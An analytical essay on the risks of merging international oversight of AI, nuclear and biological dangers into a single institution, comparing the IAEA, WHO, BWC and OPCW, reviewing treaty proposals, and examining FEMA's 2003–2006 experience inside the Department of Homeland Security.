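# The Risks of Putting AI, Nuclear and Biological Oversight in One Institution

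## The four hazards and the bodies that would be merged

Researchers who study global catastrophes often group nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together, but governments deal with them separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear material and promotes peaceful nuclear uses. The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency, coordinates international health work, including work on outbreaks. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned biological weapons since 1975. AI has no treaty or agency of comparable weight. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reports a 2019 survey of the arrangements for eight types of global danger, which found no central body with the power to coordinate responses or foresee threats.

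Some writers propose to fill that gap with a single institution, largely because the dangers overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone design a pathogen is not clearly the responsibility of any existing body. But consolidation, which means putting several dangers under one institution's oversight, has four hazards. AI may dominate the agenda, leaving biosecurity neglected. A single failure may disable oversight of every danger at once. A body that decides by consensus may act too slowly to oversee AI. And the organisations that already do the work may resist the change.

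### Degrees of consolidation

Merging comes in degrees, and the hazards vary with them. The loosest form is coordination, in which bodies exchange information or run joint projects but each keeps its own treaty, staff and money. If a joint project collapses, each body carries on with its own work. Some bodies already coordinate this way. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) mentions a joint publication with WHO on radiotherapy equipment, which helped the two avoid serving the same needs twice. The IAEA and WHO also both applied for observer status at the BWC's annual meeting in December 2025.

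A shared secretariat goes a step further. Each treaty keeps its own parties and decisions, but one staff serves them all. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs is a mild example. According to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), the office's mandates cover nuclear disarmament, the BWC, cooperation with the chemical weapons inspectorate, autonomous weapons and AI in the military. The office supports negotiations and offers expertise but has no standing inspectorate.

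The next arrangement is one agency working under several treaties, as the IAEA does within the nuclear field. It applies safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and under regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of whole continents. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that check whether civil nuclear material has gone to weapons. The same inspectors, leadership and budget serve all of these treaties, but the legal duties remain separate, so a state could leave one treaty and stay bound by another.

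The tightest form of merger is one treaty with one agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for a single danger, having created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry it out. The same design covering AI, nuclear and biological dangers would have one founding text, one conference of member states and one budget. A state that wanted to leave because of the AI clauses would have to leave the nuclear ones too.

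### What there is to merge

The candidates differ enormously in size and in what they are allowed to do.

| Body | Latest budget | Staff | How it decides | Inspection powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1m regular budget for 2026 | About 2,500 | Simple majority; two-thirds for the budget | Inspects nuclear material and sites under agreements with states |
| WHO | $4.2bn for 2026–27 | 8,569 at the end of 2025; projection of 7,283 for mid-2026 | Simple majority; two-thirds for treaties and other important questions | None; needs a government's consent to enter |
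| BWC, with its Implementation Support Unit (ISU) | About $2.1m a year | Four posts | Consensus | None; complaints go to the UN Security Council |
| OPCW | €82.9m for 2026 | About 500 (2019) | Seeks consensus; two-thirds vote if that fails | Routine inspections of declared sites and chemical plants; challenge inspections at a member's request |

The biological weapons treaty is the exception because its 189 member states have no organisation to implement it, only the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), which they set up in 2006 and have renewed at each review conference since. The unit is part of the UN disarmament office in Geneva, but the treaty's members pay for all of it, according to the ISU's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). *The Next 50 Years* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit,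 compares the unit's $2.1 million budget with roughly $94 million for the OPCW, about forty-five times as much. WHO's yearly budget is about a thousand times the ISU's.

The high cost of inspection explains part of the difference. The IAEA spends 39% of its operating budget on verification, or €171.4 million in 2026, which is twice the OPCW's entire budget. The OPCW (2025) budgeted €33.2 million for verification in 2026, when it planned 210 inspections under the treaty's article on the chemical industry. Having a merged body inspect laboratories or data centres as well would add costs on this scale.

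None of the larger bodies has money to spare. The IAEA's secretariat asked for a budget that would keep pace with prices and got one frozen in cash terms. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) warned that a run of such budgets amounts to real cuts, but still supported the next one "in the spirit of consensus". WHO is losing almost a quarter of its staff after the United States withdrew, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts*. A merged institution would inherit these shortages, and adding any new subject would require new funding or cuts to existing work.

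The decision rules matter as much as the money. When the OPCW's members moved to a two-year budget, 102 states voted in favour, 12 voted against and 18 abstained, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Under a consensus rule, any one of the twelve could have blocked the change. The BWC decides by consensus, and in December 2025 its members could not agree even on a programme of work for their annual meeting, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records.

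AI instead has mostly discussion, research and voluntary testing. Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 survey found that international law did not directly govern the development of highly capable AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, was hosting annual AI summits, but its mandate covered areas such as radio infrastructure. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI and human rights, which its parties apply through their own laws. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. A group of national AI institutes also compares testing methods. None of these can send inspectors into a data centre or order a company to stop training a model. A merged body would therefore inherit no inspectorate and very little money from the AI side, although AI receives a great deal of political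 attention.

### What would count for and against each hazard

Agenda crowding means that one subject takes money, staff or leaders' time from the others in the same body. It occurs only if the smaller subject loses resources after the merger that it would otherwise have kept. A falling share of the budget isn't enough to show this. If the ISU joined a new agency with a budget of $500 million and its own allotment doubled to $4.2 million, biology would get less than 1% of the agency's money but still be better off than before. A fall in the amount isn't enough either if similar work outside the agency lost as much over the same years. WHO's recent cuts, for example, shrank its work on disease without any merger.

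One subject can dominate an institution's agenda without crowding out the others. The UN's budget for its disarmament office names weapons of mass destruction as the primary concern, "in particular nuclear weapons", and about twenty of the twenty-six entries in its list of mandates on such weapons are about nuclear arms. But the General Assembly and its members chose those mandates, and the list isn't evidence that biology once had more or would have more in an office of its own. The IAEA's work on nuclear security is harder to interpret, because EU members complain that it depends too heavily on voluntary contributions. Older subjects might have first claim on the regular budget, or governments might just be unwilling to pay for nuclear security. Deciding between these explanations would take evidence about how the money would otherwise have been spent.

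A single body can move money between its programmes. OPCW members noted in their latest budget decision that in some years unspent funds had been moved out of the international cooperation programme. One defence is a ring-fenced budget, which by rule can be spent on only one purpose. The OPCW has just created one for its mission in Syria, starting with €438,498. Any balance carries over from year to year, and any money left at the end goes back to the member states unless they agree on another use. The members also declared that the fund set no precedent, which suggests they are somewhat reluctant to ring-fence money routinely.

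A single point of failure is one part whose loss disables every function that depends on it. The part could be a founding treaty, a director, a computer network or a building. In December 2021 demonstrators forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters, and the organisation is still paying for the security works that followed. If nuclear, biological and AI inspectors had all worked in that building, all of them would have been exposed. An event is a real case of this hazard only if the shared part fails, at least two functions stop with it, and there is good reason to think that separate bodies would have kept going. If one branch collapses while the others carry on, or if a shock would have brought down separate bodies too, that counts against the hazard.

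The worry about speed concerns the consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no member state objects. A case supports this worry if most members want a measure, one or a few block it, and the technology has changed by the time they agree. A consensus body that acts quickly is evidence against it. So is a voting body that takes just as long, because then the delay comes from disagreement and a different rule would not have prevented it. A merged institution would not have to use consensus, as the OPCW's vote shows. But merging may create more room for issue linkage, where a state blocks progress on one subject until it gets what it wants on another. Putting more subjects in one negotiation lets a state block more, but it also lets other states offer more in return, so linkage that produces a deal counts in favor of merging.

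Turf resistance is opposition by an organisation, or by the states and ministries behind it, to a change that would take away its tasks, money or standing. This motive is hard to prove because people rarely admit to opposing a reform to protect their budget. Rhodes and Kemp report, for instance, that the ITU met resistance when it tried to expand its role in internet governance. Whether that was turf resistance depends on who resisted and what they stood to lose. A fair test is whether the objector would still object if it kept all its tasks, money and standing. If so, the objection is about the merits of the change and should be answered on those terms. To count as turf resistance, the opposition must also block the merger, weaken it, or make the merged body work worse. A body that welcomes the change, or complains but then cooperates, is evidence against the hazard.

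### How merging changes the odds of failure

Some of the dispute over single points of failure is about arithmetic. If three separate bodies each oversee one danger, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing over some fixed period, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance that all three work is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance that at least one fails is 27.1%.

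If one merged body did all three jobs and had the same 10% chance of failing as each separate body, all three dangers would go uncovered 10% of the time and none would the other 90%. The expected number of uncovered dangers is 0.3 whether the bodies are merged or separate, but merging makes the failures happen at the same time.

| Dangers left uncovered | Three independent bodies | Three bodies, half the risk shared | One merged body |
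|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 80.8% | 90% |
| One | 24.3% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Expected number | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Whether it is worse for gaps in oversight to occur together depends on how harm grows with their number. If harm rises in proportion to the number of gaps, the two arrangements are equal. If three gaps are more than three times as bad as one, merging does more harm. This happens when the bodies back each other up. For example, either an AI inspectorate or a biological one might notice someone using AI to build a pathogen, and one working body may be enough. Merging makes the loss of all oversight a hundred times more likely, and the merged body would have to cut its failure rate from 10% to 0.1% to offset this.

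The comparison reverses in favor of merging if a single gap in oversight is enough to cause disaster. Working nuclear inspections don't make a pandemic less deadly. In that case, the relevant risk is the chance that at least one body fails, which merging cuts from 27.1% to 10%. The merged body could be more than twice as likely to fail as each of the old ones and still lower that risk.

For global dangers this second view seems more natural. But it somewhat overstates the benefit of merging, because not every gap in oversight leads to a catastrophe. Suppose each uncovered danger has an independent 10% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, with separate bodies and 0.1 × (1 − 0.9³), or 2.71%, with a merged body, so most of the advantage of merging disappears.

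The weakest assumption here is that the bodies are independent of one another. Much the same governments fund all of them, and these governments tend to pay more than one of them late. The OPCW's members called on 32 states to clear their arrears, and EU members described repeated cash shortages at the IAEA caused by late payments. A financial crisis or a rupture between great powers could hit all the bodies at once, whether or not they were merged.

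The middle column of the table assumes a 5% chance of a shock that disables all three bodies together. Each body's own problems bring its total risk of failure back up to 10%. Separate bodies now all fail 5.0% of the time, so merging them doubles the risk of total loss instead of multiplying it by a hundred. The chance that at least one separate body fails is 19.2%, so merging also reduces that risk by less than before. If all the risk is shared, separate and merged bodies do equally well.

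The same column can also describe a merged agency whose branches could still fail one at a time. Consolidation is therefore a matter of how much the branches share. Three treaties with one secretariat share staff and premises, but a dispute over one treaty can leave the others intact, whereas a single treaty puts the legal basis at risk too. The 10% is also debatable, because pooled money and deeper staffing might make a merged agency sturdier than the bodies it replaced, or its prominence might attract more enemies.

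### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody has built the merged institution, so the evidence has to come from similar cases, such as real mergers, near-mergers, and rival bodies in one field. A useful case has a known beginning and outcome, and some record of money, staff or decisions from before and after the change. Eight cases come reasonably close to that standard. The two American cases are the disaster agency that Congress moved into a counterterrorism department and the office that handled chemical, biological and nuclear threats together from 2017 to 2026. The four international cases are the weapons inspections in Iraq, the BWC, WHO with its rivals, and three chemical treaties that share a secretariat. The two cases that involve AI directly are biosecurity funding in the years when AI became a priority and the AI institutes that test models for biological and nuclear risks.

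A set of cases like this is skewed towards failures, because failed mergers lead to inquiries and auditors' reports, while successful ones may leave little to read. A simple count of bad outcomes would therefore prove very little. The chemical treaties and the AI institutes partly offset this skew, since they combine subjects and are still running.

The national cases are also only partial analogies for an international body. A legislature can order two agencies to merge, fund the merged agency and abolish it if it performs poorly, whereas states must consent to an international merger and can later leave. American experience is most useful on agenda crowding, because directors of national and international agencies face similar limits on time and money. It is less useful on turf resistance, since a president can overrule an unwilling department but no one has that power over states, and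 it is of almost no use on consensus. It may understate the risk of a single point of failure, because other parts of a government can step in when one office breaks down, while an international agency with sole legal authority might have no backup.

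## Proposals for one treaty or agency, and the case for and against

Very few authors seem to have proposed fully merging AI, nuclear and biological oversight. The closest detailed plan is probably a proposal from the early 2010s for one treaty on dangerous new technologies, and even that leaves out nuclear weapons. Most other writers ask only whether AI should have one institution or several, so their arguments apply only partly to merging its oversight with that of other dangers.

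### One treaty for emerging technologies

Wilson proposed binding worldwide rules on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. In a shorter essay, *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) added geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and asked how states could agree on such a treaty.

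The proposal centres on a body of experts with powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. It could set laboratory safety rules, require permits or ban a technology outright in every member state. Its members would be scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. They would apply the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act against a serious danger before scientists have established how likely it is. If the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, member states would have to restrict it, and its developers could continue only if they rebutted the concern. If nobody could estimate the probability of disaster, the experts could still require cheap protection against the worst case, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons.

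Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would have to register internationally, give notice of certain experiments and open their records to inspectors. Wilson also wanted licences for DNA synthesisers, which make genetic material to order, and a review of scientific papers that might help terrorists. Disputes would go to special science courts in each country or to a new international court.

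Under this treaty, a simple or two-thirds majority of states could overrule the experts or amend the treaty, and amendments would bind all parties. Wilson's model was the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and lets its parties tighten limits on controlled chemicals by a two-thirds vote. But that vote covers only chemicals the protocol already controls, whereas Wilson would let a majority add whole new technologies. States with large AI industries might well refuse to join on those terms.

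Wilson preferred one treaty to several mainly because the technologies are likely to overlap. For example, an advanced AI might invent new biological techniques, or a weapon might combine a lethal engineered organism with a nanoparticle that releases the organism when it detects certain genes. A single treaty would also give the public one place to debate which risks to accept, and regulators could add new dangers without negotiating from scratch. Wilson considered amending the BWC instead, but thought it would need radical changes because its drafters did not have these dangers in mind.

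Wilson also argues that national rules push dangerous research abroad. The physicist Richard Seed threatened to work in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned human cloning, which he wanted to be the first to do. That is a good argument for worldwide rules, but several worldwide treaties would close the loophole as well as one.

Wilson and Baum found a problem with each of the organisations that might produce the treaty. The UN General Assembly is the most common source of global treaties, but only member states and certain UN bodies can put items on its agenda. WHO had concluded just one treaty, on tobacco, and AI fell outside its health mandate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had 34 members, compared with the UN's 193. They thought the best option was perhaps a new body that would first study the technologies and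 later draft a treaty, much as the International Union for Conservation of Nature had drafted the convention on trade in endangered species.

They also warned of "treaty fatigue", since some poor countries lack the resources to administer more treaties and some rich ones don't want to pay for them. This favours one new treaty over four. Because the plan adds a treaty without taking over the BWC or WHO, it might also meet less resistance from institutions protecting their authority than a true merger would, but it would save less money.

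### Baruch's atomic authority

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, license and inspect the rest, and do its own research so that it could recognise misuse. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules, arguing that a bomb could be used while states were still debating.

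The General Assembly had asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". But in the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, Baruch gave the authority control of atomic energy only. He mentioned biological weapons as one of the threats against which a country would need a guarantee before giving up "any winning weapons". He hoped that states would control biological weapons later, once they had succeeded with atomic ones, and compared this to learning the letter A before the rest of the alphabet. The American offer to stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones required a working system of atomic control but no controls on biological weapons. Because Baruch wanted to deal with one danger first, the plan is a forerunner of consolidation only in its ambition.

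The Baruch Plan failed, as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) recounts. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that it failed partly because Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The proposed authority would have covered only one danger, so its failure provides little evidence about combining oversight of several. It is better evidence that any powerful agency needs the consent of the leading rivals.

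### The case for merging

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, which covers only AI, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed six considerations using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They concluded that political power and efficiency favour centralisation, that slowness and the difficulty of combining strict rules with wide membership count against it, and that the effects on forum shopping and coordination depend on the institution's design.

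Their example of political power is the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking them. Without a central authority, treaties can also work against each other. The 1987 Montreal Protocol encouraged states to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. States took almost three decades to agree on an amendment that dealt with this.

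Similar conflicts could arise between AI and biology. One body might promote the free exchange of biological data while another tried to keep the same data out of AI training, and a shared governing council could settle the dispute. The WTO example is less encouraging because, as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge, the organization's power may simply reflect American support. An agency's standing in one field also gives it no legal powers in another, so nuclear inspectors could not enter a data centre until states gave them the right. The WTO's strength also weakened the environmental treaties, whose negotiators censored themselves. In a merged institution, biosecurity officials might defer to AI officials in the same way.

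The savings from shared overheads are probably modest. States belong to hundreds of environmental agreements, many of them overlapping, and have to send delegates to separate meetings, file similar reports and pay for several secretariats. This is hardest on poorer states and civil society groups, which can't send people to every meeting. A single conference on AI, biological and nuclear dangers would help them in the same way as a single conference on AI. Savings on expert staff are harder to find. A single AI agency could avoid the waste of separate AI bodies each hiring scarce machine-learning specialists, but an agency that merged AI, nuclear and biological oversight would still need different inspectors for reactors and laboratories. The BWC's budget is also so small that there is little to cut.

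Forum shopping is when a state chooses the institution that suits it best, often the most lenient one. When developing countries wanted to discuss intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, richer states pushed the subject into the World Intellectual Property Organization and then into the WTO, and largely got their way. Having only one institution makes forum shopping harder, but forum shopping can also rescue a stalled negotiation. Campaigners and some governments gave up on banning landmines through the UN's talks on conventional weapons and concluded the Ottawa Treaty elsewhere.

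Stopping governments from choosing among forums is a much weaker reason to merge AI, nuclear and biological oversight than to create a single AI agency. Several organisations discuss the same AI questions, so governments can pick among them, but a state that dislikes IAEA safeguards can't ask WHO to oversee its uranium instead. A single AI agency would therefore remove most of the choices that a merged institution would. The exception is a danger that crosses fields. If AI helps someone design a pathogen, a government that wants to avoid scrutiny can tell the AI body that the problem is biological and the biological body that it is about AI.

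Dangers that span AI and biology are the strongest argument for merging, because one director would be responsible for the whole path from the model to the laboratory. But past policy coordination suggests that looser arrangements can also work. Several international organisations have tried to cut greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often because the UN climate conference asked them to. In trade, by contrast, a general agreement on tariffs and many smaller treaties gradually came together in the WTO, but that took decades. A joint team of AI and biology staff might provide much of the benefit without a common treaty, and some national AI institutes already test models for biological risks. The overlap between AI and biology is also no reason to include nuclear reactors, which would need a separate argument about AI and nuclear weapons.

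### The case against merging

Large institutions take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues note that in 1947, nineteen countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26% after eight months of talks. In the Uruguay round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later round also covered new subjects such as services and intellectual property, so the comparison doesn't show that size alone caused the delay. But a merger of AI, nuclear and biological oversight would also involve many parties and many subjects.

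Negotiations on new technologies tend to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Both are true of AI. Slow negotiations on AI alone would delay only AI governance, but if states tried to replace the existing treaties at the same time, reforms to biological and nuclear oversight might have to wait for agreement on AI.

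A central institution can be brittle, meaning it breaks or stops working when circumstances change. Cihon and colleagues cite WHO, which critics accused of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules and who took part. Lobbying is also cheaper with only one institution to lobby. This could be worse in a merged body, because an AI company that gained influence over its leadership might affect decisions about biology too. On the other hand, if the institutions are separate, rich companies can afford to send lobbyists to all of them, while their poorer critics can't.

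A central body also creates a single point of failure for many issues. Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, though decentralisation offers less protection the more the separate bodies share the same funders. A treaty can also avoid some of this brittleness by including regular renegotiation, clauses that expire unless states renew them, or modules that states can change one at a time.

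The most serious objection to a merger is probably the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left. A narrower agreement can sometimes avoid this problem. Some observers think the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate helped climate policy by getting non-binding promises from countries not bound by the Kyoto Protocol's emissions limits.

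Merging worsens the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership because different states matter for each danger. Strict limits on the most advanced AI might work at first with only the few countries that can build it. A biological treaty needs almost every country, since working with pathogens requires no rare infrastructure. For nuclear weapons, the states that matter include India, Pakistan and Israel, which acquired them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a single treaty, negotiators might have to weaken the AI rules to keep a government from rejecting the biological ones too. Separate protocols under a common framework would mostly avoid this problem but give up much of the unity that merging was meant to achieve.

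Cihon and colleagues' conclusion gives only limited support to a broader merger. They thought a well-designed central body could be beneficial if it covered "a set of coherent issues", but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they recommended monitoring whether existing AI bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. *Fragmentation and the Future*, the journal version, keeps both the condition and the warning. AI and engineered pathogens might form a coherent set, but it is harder to see how inspections of uranium stocks belong in it.

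### Proposals for AI alone

Recent proposals mostly copy features of nuclear institutions without placing AI under them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the national AI safety institutes. Under a separate agreement supporting the agency, only countries that met its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield favors the nuclear model because AI also depends on scarce physical goods. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, compared with six to fifty-nine manufacturers for each type of nuclear-related good under export controls. This is a reason to model AI inspections on nuclear ones, but it doesn't settle whether the nuclear agency should carry them out.

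In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose giving a network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause the development of dangerous models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 plan for a UN-convened agency, which the United States and China would start negotiating immediately and set up in an initial form by 2028.

The most detailed drafts come from people who want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². A council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, with a technical body under it. *A Tentative Draft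 of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier proposal from If Anyone Builds It, has a fifteen-member council that decides mostly by majority.

Both drafts allow the technical body's director to tighten limits on AI immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. In the earlier draft, the council spends 24 hours trying to reach consensus on such changes and then votes. A merged institution could adopt the same procedure for its AI work, so the need for speed isn't a decisive reason to keep AI separate.

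These authors give some reasons for a new AI institution but seem to say little directly against a shared one. According to a note to the earlier draft, the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign work to the IAEA because the agency already existed, whereas no such body exists for AI. That explains why something new has to be built, but not why an existing agency could not host it. Scher and colleagues come closer to an argument against merging when they say that an agreement is most flexible if few parties have to approve changes. They want to centralise only what must be centralised, and they expect several agreements even within AI, as there are for nuclear weapons. Adding biological and nuclear oversight would probably bring more states into the council and make changes harder.

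*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of the nuclear comparison think governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. If the critics are right, a merger would tie oversight that most states accept to oversight that they still dispute. Some researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues doubt that states will conclude even an AI-only treaty soon, and would rather strengthen links between existing bodies. A treaty covering all three dangers would presumably be even harder to conclude.

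The shortage of proposals for a full merger is only weak evidence against one. Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* (2023) counted forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions, but it reviewed organisations focused on AI, so it would tend to miss plans for broader ones. Rhodes and Kemp found only a handful of studies on whether international law or the UN is fit to handle global catastrophic risks. People who specialise in one danger may not have considered an institution that covers several.

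## A disaster agency inside a counterterrorism department, 2003 to 2006

In November 2002 the US Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, merging twenty-two agencies mainly to protect the country from terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. One of them, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), had about 2,500 permanent employees and dealt with disasters of every kind. It joined the department in March 2003. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina devastated the Gulf Coast and flooded New Orleans. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reported in *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) that more than 1,500 people died and tens of thousands went without basic necessities for almost a week.

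By the following February, Weitz (2006) noted, many observers had already decided that FEMA failed because a department focused on terrorism gave natural disasters too little money and attention, which would be a case of agenda crowding. The House inquiry's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, and the Senate report's chapter on the agency, *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, are detailed enough to check how far that explanation holds.

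### How FEMA lost its preparedness work

Emergency managers divide their work into mitigation (reducing risks in advance), preparedness, response and recovery. The government set up FEMA in 1979 partly to keep these tasks together. In 2002 the Bush administration wanted FEMA to handle preparedness for terrorism as well, but Congress gave that job to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department and had close ties to the police. As the Heritage Foundation explains, FEMA kept the main responsibility for preparing for other disasters.

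The law also barred the department from diminishing functions unrelated to homeland security without Congress's approval. The first secretary, Tom Ridge, still moved many of FEMA's preparedness grants to the terrorism office in January 2004. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had warned Ridge that the change could lead to an "ineffective and uncoordinated response". Bruce Baughman, who ran Alabama's emergency agency, told senators that state officials now saw FEMA's staff only during disasters.

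In July 2005 Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced that FEMA would lose the rest of its preparedness work. He argued that preparedness should also draw on the Coast Guard, intelligence staff and other parts of the department. The fire chiefs' association supported the plan. The transfer took effect in October 2005, so it can't have caused the failures in August.

### Where the money and planning went

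The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Homeland Security* (2005), published just before Katrina, found that almost three of every four dollars in the department's 2005 grants for police, fire and other emergency services went to terrorism programmes. These received about $2.4 billion, compared with about $960 million for programmes covering all hazards. The two largest terrorism programmes had grown from $130 million in 2001 to almost $2 billion. Grants for all hazards had also grown, but more slowly, so the terrorism programmes were mostly getting new money rather than money taken from other programmes. The main exception was a programme for fire departments, whose funding fell from $750 million in 2004 to $715 million in 2005.

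The department based its preparedness goals on fifteen emergency scenarios, twelve of which were attacks. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and a flu pandemic. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote the scenarios and left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. Officials said they were less worried about natural disasters because they had so much experience and data to plan with. But the planning was less lopsided than the scenarios make it look, because preparing for an attack often helps in a hurricane. GAO judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted, such as search and rescue, were useful for all hazards.

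The grant rules still got in the way of some useful purchases. Terry Ebbert, the head of homeland security in New Orleans, asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for rescuing people from floods, but did not get approval. Department officials answered such complaints by saying that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also help in an attack, and that grants had paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment in 2004.

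FEMA's budget is a better test of crowding than the grants. Brown claimed that the agency's core operating budget had shrunk by 14.8% since it joined the department, and that the agency had lost another $80 million in 2003 and $90 million in 2004. The department denied that these were real cuts and gave the House inquiry a breakdown. The totals are as follows.

| Where FEMA's money went, 2003 and 2004 | Amount |
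|---|---|
| Audits of disaster relief by the department's inspector general | $43.4m |
| Preparedness work that moved to other offices | $38.6m |
| General cut to pay for the department's management | $34.0m |
| Unspent money from the 2002 Olympics, used to start the department | $30.6m |
| Other start-up costs | $12.0m |
| A shortfall at the Transportation Security Administration | $5.5m |
| Shared services and websites | $5.4m |

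Much of this money moved with the task it funded, and the Olympics money was left over. FEMA's clearest losses were the general cut, the other start-up costs and the transport security shortfall, which total $51.5 million. Only the $5.5 million for transport security went directly to another agency's security work. The rest paid for running a new department, which is a cost of merging but not really agenda crowding.

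The department probably did more harm by refusing FEMA new money. FEMA asked for $100 million for 2004 to plan for catastrophes. For 2005 it asked for $20 million to plan housing for survivors and $80 million to improve its national response teams. The department turned down all these requests, according to the Senate inquiry. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's head of response until February 2005, thought planning for New Orleans was important enough to take money from other parts of the response budget, but shortages helped delay the planning. FEMA began Hurricane Pam, an exercise to plan for a catastrophic storm there, but then lost the funding for its staff to attend follow-up workshops.

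The national response teams, which lead federal work at a disaster, had 125 to 175 members each after the 2001 attacks but about 25 by the time of the inquiry. From 2004 they had no money for exercises. The team that went to New Orleans was new, had never trained together and lacked equipment. When Katrina struck, FEMA had about 500 vacancies, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting directors.

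These were real losses of capacity, so they are stronger evidence than the share of grants, but it is less clear that the focus on terrorism caused them. The White House budget office also rejected some of FEMA's requests, and it would have had the same power over an independent FEMA. Some of the weaknesses were older than the merger. Twelve studies since 1992 had found problems with the reservists who make up most of FEMA's workforce in a disaster, and many experienced employees were reaching retirement age.

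### Limited attention at the top

Crowding can also happen when leaders have too little time. *Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) develops a theory of how the way government agencies organise attention affects their response to politicians' demands. It illustrates the theory by tracing federal agencies' attention to terrorism as the subject rose on the national agenda in the 1980s and 1990s and became prominent after the 2001 attacks.

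Researchers found a paradox in the new department, which centralised attention to terrorism. Leaders concentrate authority at the top to control what policy is made and how fast, but they can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they control much less than they expect.

This suggests how crowding could happen even if nobody wanted to neglect hurricanes. An independent FEMA director could make many decisions alone, while Brown needed approval from a secretary who was also responsible for borders, airports and intelligence. However, May and colleagues use the history to illustrate a theory, and it doesn't show how much better prepared FEMA would have been outside the department.

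### Other explanations for the failure

Poor leadership explains much of what went wrong. Brown had little or no relevant experience before joining FEMA as its lawyer in February 2001, and had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association. Patrick Rhode, who was in charge at headquarters while Brown travelled to the Gulf Coast, had arranged events for George W. Bush's presidential campaign. In January 2005 consultants from MITRE, a non-profit firm, interviewed eleven senior FEMA executives, who complained about unqualified political appointees. Tolbert told the Senate committee's staff that such appointees were "what killed us".

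The merger did not cause this problem, since Brown was already acting deputy director in 2001. FEMA had also failed under weak leaders when it was independent. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the National Academy of Public Administration called the agency "a patient in triage", and it recovered under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager. Brown, who resigned two weeks after Katrina, also had an obvious reason to blame the department. But some of the evidence comes from other people. In June 2004, FEMA's disaster coordinators warned him in a memo that the national response teams were unprepared and had "zero funding" for training, exercises or equipment.

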